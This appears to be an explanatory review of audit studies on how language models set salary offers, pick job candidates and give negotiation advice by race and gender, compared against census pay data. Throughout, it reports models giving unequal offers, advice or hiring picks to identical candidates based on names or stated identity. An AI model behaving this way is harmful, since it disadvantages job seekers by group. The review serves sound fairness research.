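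The activities mentioned also differed by group. The Asian versions listed professional networks, Asian languages and education or work experience involving Asia, while the White versions listed an alumni network and volunteer mentoring. A model might value language skills or international experience in any candidate. Language skills can't be the whole explanation, since the Hispanic versions mentioned fluent Spanish but usually ranked below the Asian ones. Within each group, men and women had the same activities, so the activities can't explain the gender gap.

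These details may help explain why Asian men rank so differently in the two studies. Both tested GPT-3.5, which ranked Asian men first of the eight groups in both roles in the 2026 study but seventh in the reconstructed 2024 averages with biographies. The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. The studies also differed in their jobs, prompts and signals of race, including the possibly immigrant-sounding Asian names in the 2024 experiment. The model recommended a salary in the 2024 experiment but predicted one in the study by Keita and colleagues. A prediction might follow actual pay more closely, though neither study tested this.

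### A closer match with adjusted pay

Because the candidates in these experiments have identical qualifications, Alonso-Villar and del Rio's adjusted wages are a better comparison than the ACS medians. Their order is Asian men, White men, Hispanic men, Asian women, Black men and White women, with Black and Hispanic women tied for last.

All nine usable combinations from Keita and colleagues rank the groups more like the adjusted wages than like the ACS medians. Their ρ ranges from 0.40 to 0.84 with the adjusted wages and from 0.14 to 0.67 with the medians. The 2024 offers are also closer to the adjusted wages. For the 18 occupations with earnings data, ρ is 0.33 with the medians and 0.61 with the adjusted wages for Llama 3, and −0.10 and 0.24 for GPT-3.5.

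The adjusted wages rank Hispanic men above Asian women and Black men above White women, as do most of the model results. But Black men are only fifth in the adjusted wages, which therefore do not explain why they rank first or second so often in the models' figures.

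## Why the gaps in model offers are narrower

The gap between the highest and lowest ACS medians is $43,079, which is 63 percent of White men's median, while Nghiem and colleagues report that the models' average offers differ by no more than 5 percent. The next table recalculates the spreads from their published group averages, with White men's ACS median set to 100.

| | Highest group | Lowest group | Spread, as a percentage of White men's figure |
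|---|---|---|---|
| ACS earnings | 122 | 59 | 63% |
| GPT-3.5, name only | 114 | 113 | about 1% |
| Llama 3, name only | 126 | 120 | about 5% |
| GPT-3.5, with biography | 143 | 141 | about 1% |
| Llama 3, with biography | 166 | 163 | about 2% |

Llama 3's offers with names alone have the widest spread, at 6 points on the ACS scale, or about 5 percent of the model's average offer to White men's names. The ACS spread is at least ten times as wide on either basis.

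Averaging across occupations hides some of the differences, because a group can get higher offers in one job and lower offers in another. With biographies, the spread within a single occupation averages 1.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and 2.6 percent for Llama 3, if gaps that were not statistically significant count as zero. The overall spreads in the same data are 1.2 and 1.5 percent. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in an audit where most models offered women less than men. Pooling all industries shrank the gap to under 3 cents on the dollar. Even the spreads within occupations are far smaller than 63 percent.

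### Men and women in the same occupation

A fairer test compares men and women within occupations, where the ACS gap averages 13.03 percent across the 16 occupations with data. Measured the same way, the models' average gaps in those occupations are far smaller.

| | Name only | With biography |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.14% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 | 0.42% | 1.01% |

Nghiem and colleagues also measured how far each model's gap was from the ACS gap in the same occupation. The average difference was between 12.2 and 12.9 percentage points. If the models had made identical offers to men and women in every occupation, the average difference would have been 13.0 points, so their gaps were hardly closer to the ACS gaps than no gap would have been.

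Part of the drop from 63 to 13 percent comes from leaving out race. Nobody has published a within-occupation ACS spread for all eight groups in these jobs, but Alonso-Villar and del Rio's estimates give a rough idea of its size. The adjusted wage gap between Hispanic women and White men was 30 percent, and about half of it arose within occupations. That leaves a gap of roughly 15 percent between Hispanic women and White men with similar characteristics in the same occupations.

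The 2024 experiment gave every group the same jobs and qualifications, which explains most of the difference between its pay gaps and those in the ACS. For Hispanic women, adjusting for occupation and measured characteristics shrinks the raw wage gap from 43 percent to about 15 percent. The remaining gap may partly reflect differences that the survey does not record, such as specialty or employer, which the experiment also removes. Still, 15 percent is three times Llama 3's widest spread, so the design is probably not the only cause.

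### Round numbers

Models also tend to give round numbers, which can hide gaps. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) asked four versions of ChatGPT to recommend an opening salary figure for a recent graduate negotiating with Google. The answers were usually in steps of $5,000. The researchers found 30 statistically significant differences between pairs of pronoun conditions, but in 16 of those pairs the medians were the same.

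Suppose a model's offer works like an exact figure rounded to the nearest $5,000, and a woman's name lowers the exact figure by $800. If the exact figures are spread evenly, 16 percent of women are offered $5,000 less than they would be with a man's name, and the rest are offered the same amount. The median gap is then usually zero, but the mean gap is still $800. Rounding can therefore explain why the 2024 experiment's median offers to men and women were almost identical, but not why the means were also close.

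Rounding to the nearest $5,000 can shrink the mean gap when all the candidates look alike, as they do in prompts that give only a name. If the figure before rounding is $86,000 for every male accountant and a woman's name lowers it to $85,200, both round to $85,000 and the gap disappears. In other jobs, the two figures may fall on either side of a rounding boundary, making the gap $5,000.

The offers in the 2024 experiment fit this account fairly well. With names alone, Llama 3's offers to men and women differed significantly in only 12 of 28 occupations, but the average gap in those 12 was 3.75 percent. With biographies, its significant gaps averaged 1.17 percent. Nghiem and colleagues had expected the biographies to reduce disparities, but across the 16 occupations with ACS data, both models' average gender gaps more than doubled, possibly because varied biographies put some candidates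 close to a boundary in almost every occupation.

Rounding can also make a gap look larger than it is. When the graduate asked, GPT-4o's median recommendation was $140,000 with "he" pronouns and $135,000 with "she" pronouns, but the means differed by only $809.

### Salary as a property of the job

Another likely cause is that models link salaries to jobs much more strongly than to the people who hold them. The best evidence comes from *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), in which van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 U.S. occupations. The prompt named only the occupation and the country. The model filled in a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography, so it could make the men older or more senior and give them higher salaries.

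Van der Linden and colleagues compared the salaries of workers invented by four models with official pay data from the CPS. In the CPS data, men earned $7,592 more than women in the median occupation. Among the invented workers, the median gap was $0 for GPT-4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, and $750 for Gemini 2.5, although one chart's caption gives $0 for all four. Actual male software developers earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but three of the models gave male and female developers identical salaries. The researchers conclude that the models largely treat salary as "a property of the occupation".

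This comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations per model, partly because the models often made every worker in an occupation the same gender. Round salary figures may also have hidden small differences. If the researchers compared men's and women's median salaries within each occupation, the medians could be equal even if the means differed by 1 percent.

Salaries in model answers depend on more than the job, though. Geiger and colleagues kept the job constant (program manager in the San Francisco Bay Area) and varied the graduate's pronouns, university and major, as well as whether the graduate or the employer was asking. Each version of ChatGPT answered 98,800 prompts.

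| Change in the prompt | Change in the recommended salary |
|---|---|
| "He" instead of "she", graduate asking | about +$1,000 |
| Harvard, MIT, Stanford or Princeton instead of no university | +$4,241 to +$8,090 |
| Computer science instead of history | about +$18,500 |
| Graduate asking instead of employer | +$4,321 to +$22,907 |

The $18,500 is an average over the four versions, and the ranges show the lowest and highest results. Gender changed the recommendation by about 1 percent, much less than the major or an elite university did. A likely explanation is that salary guides and job ads often show what a degree is worth but rarely list separate salaries for men and women. Developers also train models to avoid stereotypes, which may reduce the gender gap further. None of these experiments can separate the two explanations.

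A detail can have a large effect on a model's salary offers without being a sensible basis for pay. Three of the four versions recommended higher salaries for graduates of Hogwarts, the wizard school in the Harry Potter books, than for graduates with no university listed. The average premium across all four versions was about $1,400, larger than the gap between "he" and "she".

An earlier study, *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (Salinas, Shah and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern for gender. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Meta's first LLaMA model to suggest jobs, with average pay, for a friend who had just been laid off. For job titles that matched official data, ChatGPT gave almost equal pay for men and women. LLaMA's figures differed by gender, but less than actual pay does.

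Some newer models show much larger gaps. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* reports that models recommended higher salary targets to men than to otherwise identical women, by $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B and by $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude gap is about twice the $7,592 gap in the official data that van der Linden and colleagues used. It may be less extreme as a percentage, because the study was about managers and consultants, who earn more than most workers. The salary ranges that the models recommended were also $919 to $6,892 wider for men.

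The task may explain part of this result. A negotiation target depends on a judgment about how ambitious the candidate should be, while an offer depends more on what the job usually pays. Yamshchikov (2025) and his coauthors found that assigning a model an identity made little difference to its scores on a knowledge test but led to pronounced bias in its salary negotiation advice. However, Geiger and colleagues also asked for negotiation advice and found a gender gap of only about 1 percent, so the choice of model probably matters too.

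### Whether narrower gaps are fairer

Identical candidates should get the same offer, so even a 1 percent gap departs slightly from equal treatment. Most of the gaps in model offers are much narrower than those in the labor market, but that does not show that models would set pay more fairly.

To find out whether a model is fairer than the people it might replace, researchers would need to have both set pay for the same candidates. Neither the ACS nor the résumé experiments with human employers provide that comparison.

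The argument also depends on the remaining gaps being too small to matter. A 1 percent gap on GPT-3.5's average offer with biographies would cost a worker about $980 a year. If later raises are percentages of current pay, the gap persists and grows in dollars. Keita and colleagues cite a European Union rule that requires a joint pay assessment when an employer can't justify a gender gap of at least 5 percent within a category of workers. Most of the average gaps in these experiments are well below 5 percent.

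However, the rule applies to individual employers, and many employers could use the same model. A candidate who gets a low offer from one company can usually try another, but that helps less if the same model sets both offers. Van der Linden and colleagues, who had four models invent workers, raise a related concern. Three of the models made similar assumptions about who does which job, so switching models would not give users much variety.

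Models that generate equal salary offers for men and women can still advise them differently on what to negotiate. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, the models ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. They tended to rank remote work, parental leave and reduced hours higher for women, and stock options, relocation assistance and salary increases higher for men. The prompts did not mention children or preferences about hours. A woman who followed such advice and cut her hours below 35 a week would not be counted in the main census table, so her lower earnings would not widen the gap it shows.

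### Who gets which job

The overall pay gap can be wide even when everyone in the same job is paid equally, as in the earlier two-job example. A model that screens applicants or suggests jobs could produce such a gap without offering two people different salaries for the same position.

For *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used 332,044 job ads to test six fairly small open models. They asked the models which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. The ads are from India, so the results may not apply to the United States. About a third of the ads stated a salary range. In those ads, the employer had already set the pay, so any pay gap had to come from which jobs the models chose women for.

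The researchers adjusted each model's cutoff so that it chose the woman for half the jobs. They report the pay gaps in log points, which are close to percentages for small gaps.

| Model | Pay in jobs where the model chose the woman, compared with jobs where it chose the man |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 15 log points higher (about 16%) |
| Llama-3.1 | 9 log points lower (about 9%) |
| Granite | 9 log points lower (about 9%) |
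| Qwen | 14 log points lower (about 13%) |
| Gemma | 65 log points lower (about 48%) |
| Ministral | 84 log points lower (about 57%) |

Ministral's gap is the largest but also one of the least reliable. The model chose the woman for 1.4 percent of jobs with the original prompt, but for 99.9 percent after the researchers reversed the order of "Mr." and "Ms." Its choices evidently depended far more on the order than on gender. The adjusted cutoff corrects for this only if the order has a similar effect on every ad. The same reversal barely changed Llama-3.1's rate, from 41.0 to 41.1 percent, so its smaller gap is more credible.

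Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also examined Llama-3.1's original choices, without the adjusted cutoff. The jobs for which it chose women paid 3 log points less than those for which it chose men. The gap reversed within the same occupation and state, and disappeared after further adjustment for differences such as full-time or part-time work. A check limited to pay within occupations would have missed the disadvantage to women.

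Salinas and colleagues found a much larger gap between nationalities, this time for jobs in the United States. Their prompts said that the laid-off friend might have to return to a particular country. The median pay for the jobs ChatGPT suggested was about $30,000 for Mexican candidates and between $85,000 and $106,000 for the 18 other nationalities. The difference came largely from the types of jobs it suggested. In two of the three prompts, software and engineering jobs appeared in more than 90 percent of answers for every other nationality, but in less than 15 percent for Mexican candidates.

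ChatGPT also gave low figures, $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women, when the prompt named no country. Its figures for Mexican candidates were therefore low mainly compared with those for other foreign candidates. LLaMA gave Mexican candidates its lowest figures, $45,000 for men and $43,000 for women, compared with $59,000 and $56,000 when the prompt named no country.

### Hiring choices in the 2024 experiment

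Nghiem and colleagues tested hiring as well as salaries. In the main hiring task, they gave the model eight names, one from each race and gender group, and asked it to pick the best candidate for a job. They told the model that the candidates had similar education and experience. They repeated this 400 times for each of 40 occupations. If race and gender had no effect on its choices, the model would have picked each group about 50 times per occupation.

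White women's names were the most frequent choice in 28 of the 40 occupations with GPT-3.5 and in 26 with Llama 3. White men's names were the most frequent choice in 10 occupations with GPT-3.5 and in 5 with Llama 3. Hispanic names, male or female, were the most frequent choice in no occupations with GPT-3.5 and in only three with Llama 3.

These preferences look much stronger than the gaps in salary offers, and the format of the task may be one reason. A slight preference for a name might raise a salary offer by a few hundred dollars, or by nothing after rounding. When the model has to pick one name, the same preference can decide the outcome every time. Nghiem and colleagues recommend against asking models to choose one of several candidates because doing so may magnify preferential treatment.

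A separate task with only men's names gives a rough idea of how such choices could affect pay. Each list had one White, one Black, one Hispanic and one Asian name. The next table uses the published choices for the 18 occupations with earnings data. It assumes that every occupation has the same number of openings and pays everyone the U.S. median for that occupation.

| Men's names | GPT-3.5: share of jobs | GPT-3.5: average pay in those jobs | Llama 3: share of jobs | Llama 3: average pay in those jobs |
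|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | $104,300 | 39% | $108,300 |
| Asian | 25% | $116,600 | 27% | $118,000 |
| Hispanic | 13% | $112,800 | 19% | $106,400 |
| Black | 13% | $114,900 | 15% | $102,400 |

With GPT-3.5, White men's names would get half the jobs and 47 percent of all the pay, even though everyone in an occupation earns the same. Black and Hispanic men's names would each get about 13 percent of the pay, roughly half an equal share.

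ACS medians would not reveal this disadvantage, because they cover only people with earnings. Among the men GPT-3.5 chose, Black and Hispanic men would have higher average pay than White men, the reverse of the order in the ACS. The model chose White men's names less often for surgeon (36.5 percent) than for lower-paid jobs such as photographer (66.5 percent). With Llama 3, White men would have higher average pay than Black and Hispanic men, but if surgeons are excluded, White men would have the lowest average pay with both models.

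Asian men have the highest average pay with both models, as they do in the ACS, whether or not surgeons are included. Yet Asian men's names never received the highest average salary offer in the same experiment. A model could therefore reproduce one feature of actual earnings through the candidates it chooses rather than the salaries it offers.

### How the resulting workforce would differ from the actual one

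If employers followed the models' choices from the eight-name lists, White women would gain the most. They rank only fourth in the ACS, and their names received some of the lowest salary offers in the experiment. More women would also move into occupations where men now predominate. Among the 30 occupations that Nghiem and colleagues could match with labor force data, women were the majority in 15, but women's names received most of GPT-3.5's choices in 23 and most of Llama 3's in 22. This would probably narrow the overall gender pay gap, since many male-dominated occupations pay well.

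In *Generating the Modal Worker*, all four models made nearly every invented housekeeper Hispanic, compared with about 52 percent in official data. Averaged over all occupations and models, the Hispanic and Asian shares were too high by 17 and 12 percentage points, while the White and Black shares were too low by 31 and 9 points. The models generated almost no Black workers in many occupations.

These profiles show which groups the models associate with which jobs, though they are not hiring decisions. If a model's job suggestions followed the same associations, even more Hispanic workers would end up in low-paid service jobs than do now. Other associations do not match the ACS. Gemini made 85 percent of software developers women, when the actual share is 20 percent, and Mistral's share of biologists who were Asian was 87 percentage points too high. An employer who checked only for equal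 pay within each occupation would not notice these patterns.

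## Whether models favor White men

Researchers who audit models often set the offers to White men's names at 100 percent, as earnings tables do with White men's earnings. A model favors White men if it offers them more than other candidates with the same record, whichever group is the baseline.

White men can also get higher offers simply because they are men. Suppose a model offers every man $101,000 and every woman $99,000, whatever their race. White men's offers are then $1,000 above average and higher than those of the four groups of women, but no higher than other men's. An audit shows that a model favors White men in particular only if their offers are also higher than those of Asian, Black and Hispanic men.

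Asian men earn more than White men in the census data, so a model that always offered White men the highest salaries would not reflect actual pay.

### Offers based on a name alone

The strongest evidence that models favored White men in the 2024 experiment comes from the prompts that gave only a name and an occupation. For these, Nghiem and colleagues compared each group's average offer with the average for all candidates in the occupation. The eight groups' average offers differed significantly in 9 of the 28 occupations with GPT-3.5 and in 10 with Llama 3. White men's names received above-average offers in all 9 with GPT-3.5 and in 9 of the 10 with Llama 3 (all but poet).

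A group with an even chance of being above or below average in each occupation would be above average in all nine about once in 500 tries. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the same 40 White men's names appear in every occupation, so the nine results are not independent.

A general preference for men doesn't explain the result with GPT-3.5. Its offers to men and women differed significantly in only four occupations, and women's names received more in three of them (attorney, DJ and physician). Llama 3, however, offered women's names less in 11 of the 12 occupations with a significant gender gap, so White men's lead there comes at least partly from higher offers to men in general.

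Some of the leads are large. GPT-3.5 offered pastors with White men's names 5.85 percent more than average, and Llama 3 offered surgeons with White men's names 13.29 percent more. Gaps of this size can arise even if a model gives most names one of two salaries. Suppose a model offers every surgeon either $250,000 or $350,000, and the overall average is $300,000. If 36 of the 40 White men's names get the higher salary, their average is 13 percent above the overall average. If only 8 of the 40 Black women's names get it, their average is 10 percent below the overall average.

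### Offers based on a biography

The results differ when the model also reads a biography. The next table shows the number of occupations, out of 28, in which each other group's offers were significantly lower or higher than those for White men's names.

| Names | GPT-3.5: lower than White men's | GPT-3.5: higher | Llama 3: lower than White men's | Llama 3: higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 19 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
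| Black men | 1 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Black women | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Hispanic men | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Hispanic women | 11 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Asian men | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Asian women | 13 | 5 | 11 | 3 |

Both models offered higher salaries for Black men's names than for White men's in 16 occupations, by an average of 1.0 percent with GPT-3.5 and 1.5 percent with Llama 3. Offers for White women's names were lower than for White men's by an average of 0.8 percent in 19 occupations with GPT-3.5 and 1.8 percent in 16 occupations with Llama 3. Llama 3's largest gaps for both groups were for accountants. For the same biographies, its offers were about $3,900 higher for Black men's names than for White men's, and about $5,100 lower for White women's names.

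In total across the rows, White men's names received significantly higher offers than the names of the four groups of women 49 times and lower offers 19 times with GPT-3.5, and 53 and 23 times with Llama 3. Compared with the other three groups of men, they received higher offers 13 times and lower offers 26 times with GPT-3.5, and 14 and 29 times with Llama 3. So when the models had a biography to read, they tended to favor men over women, but not White men over other men. Asian men are a partial exception, since their names received lower offers than White men's more often than higher ones.

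The two best-paid occupations, physician and surgeon, are another exception. In both, Llama 3 offered significantly higher salaries to White men's names than to those of any of the seven other groups. For surgeons, the difference ranged from about $7,300 for Black men's names to $19,800 for Hispanic women's. These jobs have little weight in a count that treats every occupation equally, but a surgeon could lose more from such a gap than most accountants would.

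Nghiem and colleagues write that White men always receive the highest or second-highest salary. That is true of the rounded figures in their chart but not of the groups' ranks, because three other groups had higher averages than White men when GPT-3.5 was given biographies. They also write that the models consistently prefer White names in both hiring and salaries, but White women's names received some of the lowest offers.

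### Why a biography might change the result

Part of the change is statistical. With biographies, each name received 20 times as many offers per occupation, so much smaller gaps could be statistically significant. A higher count of significant gaps therefore doesn't mean the models became more biased.

The gaps were often smaller when prompts included biographies. With names alone, Llama 3 offered surgeons with Black women's names about 21 percent less than those with White men's names. With biographies, the difference was 4.8 percent. One plausible reason is that the shorter prompt contains little besides a name, which may affect what sort of career the model associates with the surgeon. A biography describes the career, so the name may have less effect on the offer.

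This would explain smaller gaps but not why Black men's names moved ahead. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that the inconsistent results may be a by-product of alignment tuning, additional training that developers use to make a model's answers more helpful and acceptable. Such training might lead a model to avoid underpaying a candidate whose name suggests he is Black, and it could overcorrect.

They did not test this idea, and it fits only some of their results. Developers also train models to avoid sexism, so an overcorrection should have raised offers to women's names too, yet White women's names usually received lower offers than White men's. The models also rarely picked Black candidates in the hiring task, although an overcorrection for racial bias should have led to more of them being picked. Researchers could test the idea directly by comparing Llama 3 before and after alignment tuning,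 since Meta has published both versions, although the untuned version may not reliably answer with a salary.

### Another audit of salary offers

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, also asked models for initial salary offers, but only for Black and White candidates. They used 40 first names, ten for each combination of race and gender. All the White candidates had the surname Becker and all the Black candidates had the surname Washington, so an effect of either surname could be mistaken for an effect of race. The researchers used names to indicate race because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated it.

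The study is better known for its overall result, that White men's names got the best outcomes and Black women's the worst. But most of the 42 prompts were about something other than pay: buying something from the named person, the person's chance of winning an election or a chess match, or an athlete's ranking. For one prompt, GPT-4 suggested an opening bid for a bicycle without knowing its model or condition. The bid averaged $226 if the seller had a White man's name and $61 if the seller had a Black woman's.

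Nine of the prompts asked what a mid-size firm should offer a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. For each job, one version gave only the candidate's name, a second added an age of 35 and three years' experience, and a third also gave the candidate's previous salary. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times per name.

In eight of these nine prompts, GPT-4's average offer was higher for Black men's names than for White men's. Across all four models in the study's tables (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3), Black men's names got higher offers in 19 of 36 comparisons and White men's in 16, with one tie. White men's names got higher offers than White women's in 23 comparisons and higher offers than Black women's in 22. Many of these differences are tiny, but the pattern resembles the 2024 results with biographies, in which White men had a more consistent lead over women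 than over Black men.

For lawyers, the result depends heavily on the model and on what else is in the prompt. The next table compares the average offers for Black men's and Black women's names with those for White men's names.

| Model | Black men, name only | Black men, with age and experience | Black men, with previous salary too | Black women, name only | Black women, with age and experience | Black women, with previous salary too |
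|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1.8% | −2.3% | +0.3% | −3.8% | −10.2% | +0.7% |
| GPT-4o | −3.0% | −0.1% | +0.9% | −5.2% | −1.6% | +1.0% |
| Mistral Large | −6.3% | −0.7% | +0.1% | −14.4% | −3.0% | −0.1% |
| Llama 3 | +1.6% | −0.6% | 0.0% | −2.4% | −4.9% | −0.1% |

Mistral Large favored White men when given only a name. Its average offer was $105,320 for White men's names, $98,670 for Black men's, $92,545 for White women's and $90,190 for Black women's. But it offered security guards with White men's names less than those in the other three groups.

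Adding the candidate's age and experience shrank the gap between White men and Black women with GPT-4o and Mistral Large, but roughly doubled it with Llama 3 and nearly tripled it with GPT-4. This is evidence against the idea that more information about a candidate reliably reduces bias. Salinas and colleagues suggest that some details can bring out stereotypes associated with them. Alternatively, the models may infer different reasons, depending on the name, why a 35-year-old lawyer has only three years' experience.

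Including a previous salary nearly eliminated the gaps. Both GPT-4 and GPT-4o then gave White men's names the lowest average offer of the four groups in all three jobs, though never by more than about 1 percent. An employer could not safely rely on this method to make offers fair, because every candidate for a job in the study had the same previous salary, while actual candidates have different ones. Black women's median earnings are 64 percent of White men's in the census data, and a model that bases its offer on past pay would carry some of that difference into the next job.

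Whether such gaps are illegal is a separate question. U.S. law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentionally treating people differently because of race or sex, from disparate impact, which is a neutral practice having unequal effects without a sound justification. Salinas and colleagues regard their results as possible evidence of disparate impact. They changed names rather than race itself, and it is hard to say what "intent" would mean for a model.

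### Advice to the person asking for a salary

In other pay studies, the model advises the candidate instead of the employer. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov, Yamshchikov and colleagues, 2025) found pronounced bias in negotiation advice but little in scores on a knowledge test. Users stated their identity outright, for example "I am a Hispanic person," and asked what salary to request when applying for a junior or senior position in one of five fields in Denver. Each of four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, answered every version of the question 30 times.

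The researchers compared men with women, four racial and ethnic groups with one another, and expatriates, migrants and refugees with one another. Of the 400 comparisons, 111 were statistically significant, while about 20 would be expected by chance if the descriptions had no effect. The published total combines race, gender and migrant status, so it doesn't show how many of the 111 involved race.

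Women often got lower figures than men, and Sorokovikova and colleagues also report lower figures for people of color and Hispanic people in some cases. But when they combined the traits with the highest average salaries, they got a "Male Asian expatriate", not a White man, and the traits with the lowest gave a "Female Hispanic refugee". Those extremes match the census data. In the main comparisons, users stated only one trait at a time, so the models never advised someone who said he was both White and a man.

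People seldom state their race when they ask for salary advice, but their writing may contain clues. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether such clues affect the advice, using 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. They placed each conversation before each of 100 salary questions and had two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, answer. The questions gave the job, employer, location, education and experience, and were the same for everyone.

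Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, the opposite of its usual pattern with names. The largest average difference between groups was just over $400, or 0.4 percent of a $100,000 salary. That is smaller than most of the significant gaps in the 2024 experiment.

This design is more realistic than a list of names, but it is not a matched audit. People chose their own topics, so the groups could have differed in what they discussed even after Kearney and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and the type of conversation. Some people may also have mentioned their race or gender directly. Most of the Black users were from Africa, so the results may say little about Black Americans. The study also did not test race and gender together. If the two effects in Llama 3 simply added up, White women,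 not White men, would receive the highest salary recommendations.

### Hiring choices and ratings

A model could favor a group in hiring but not in salary offers, or the reverse. When Nghiem and colleagues had the models pick one of four men's names, GPT-3.5 picked White names most often in 30 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 18. White men therefore did better than other men in hiring, though the models picked White women's names most often when the list included both men and women. Black men's names fared poorly in hiring even though they often received higher salary offers than White men's.

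By contrast, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found hiring bias in favor of Black and female candidates. Salinas and colleagues cite two more studies in which models favored minorities. Gaebler and colleagues studied hiring, and Tamkin and colleagues studied a wide range of decisions. These results count against a general claim that language models favor White men, though none of them shows that a model would offer the favored candidates higher salaries.

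A replication by Vohra and Ravikiran found no measurable bias in hiring, lending or medical triage, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). The researchers preregistered their analysis (committed to it in advance) and compared applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

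The simplest correction for false positives divides the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so with 36 tests each result would need a p-value below about 0.14 percent. Planning the comparisons in advance also prevents researchers from reporting only the significant ones. But a small bias can easily go undetected under such a strict threshold, and a 1 percent difference in pay would be small by most standards. The replication did not measure pay, so it doesn't contradict the gaps in salary offers.

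Young and Matthews found something similar in their own medical audit, which compared patients of other groups with White men. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. When they corrected within a single model, the few differences that remained significant favored Black patients. Their estimates were much more precise for pain ratings than for decisions about opioids. In a first study with four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. A finding of no significant difference can therefore mean either that two groups fared almost equally or that the estimates were too imprecise to detect a difference.

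Vohra and Ravikiran also found that whether a model was asked to rate or rank candidates could matter as much as the candidates' names. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), five small models completed sentences with one of two names, a task that involves neither pay nor hiring. The models were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. They also leaned toward women's names and, less strongly, toward White ones, but race had the weakest effect of the four traits studied. Name order is not a problem when a model makes salary offers for one candidate at a time.

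The way a prompt signals identity also affects the results. Young and Matthews report that Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals for the same group changed a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways, and that even the direction of the bias could depend on the signal. The pay studies used first names, full names, stated identities, writing style and, in the 2026 résumé study by Keita and colleagues, details such as professional networks. Some of the studies' disagreement about White men may come from these choices rather than from the models.

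### Models released in 2026

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, and two older models. Its main test used only names typical of White people, so it compared White men only with White women. All four models gave the men higher salary targets.

The average difference was $5,820, but Claude accounts for most of it, and the other three models average about $2,500. The researchers put more weight on the consistent direction of the difference than on its average size. They also ran an earlier test in which users stated their gender. It covered three occupations and two ages, and men received higher recommendations in all six combinations, by $2,408 on average.

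Because every name was typically White, the experiment can't show whether the models would recommend as much to Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The researchers limited the names to keep the study simple, and they note that race might also affect the advice. Keita and colleagues included all eight groups, and White men ranked behind Asian and Black men in most of their results. But they used older models, which often didn't identify the White candidates as White.
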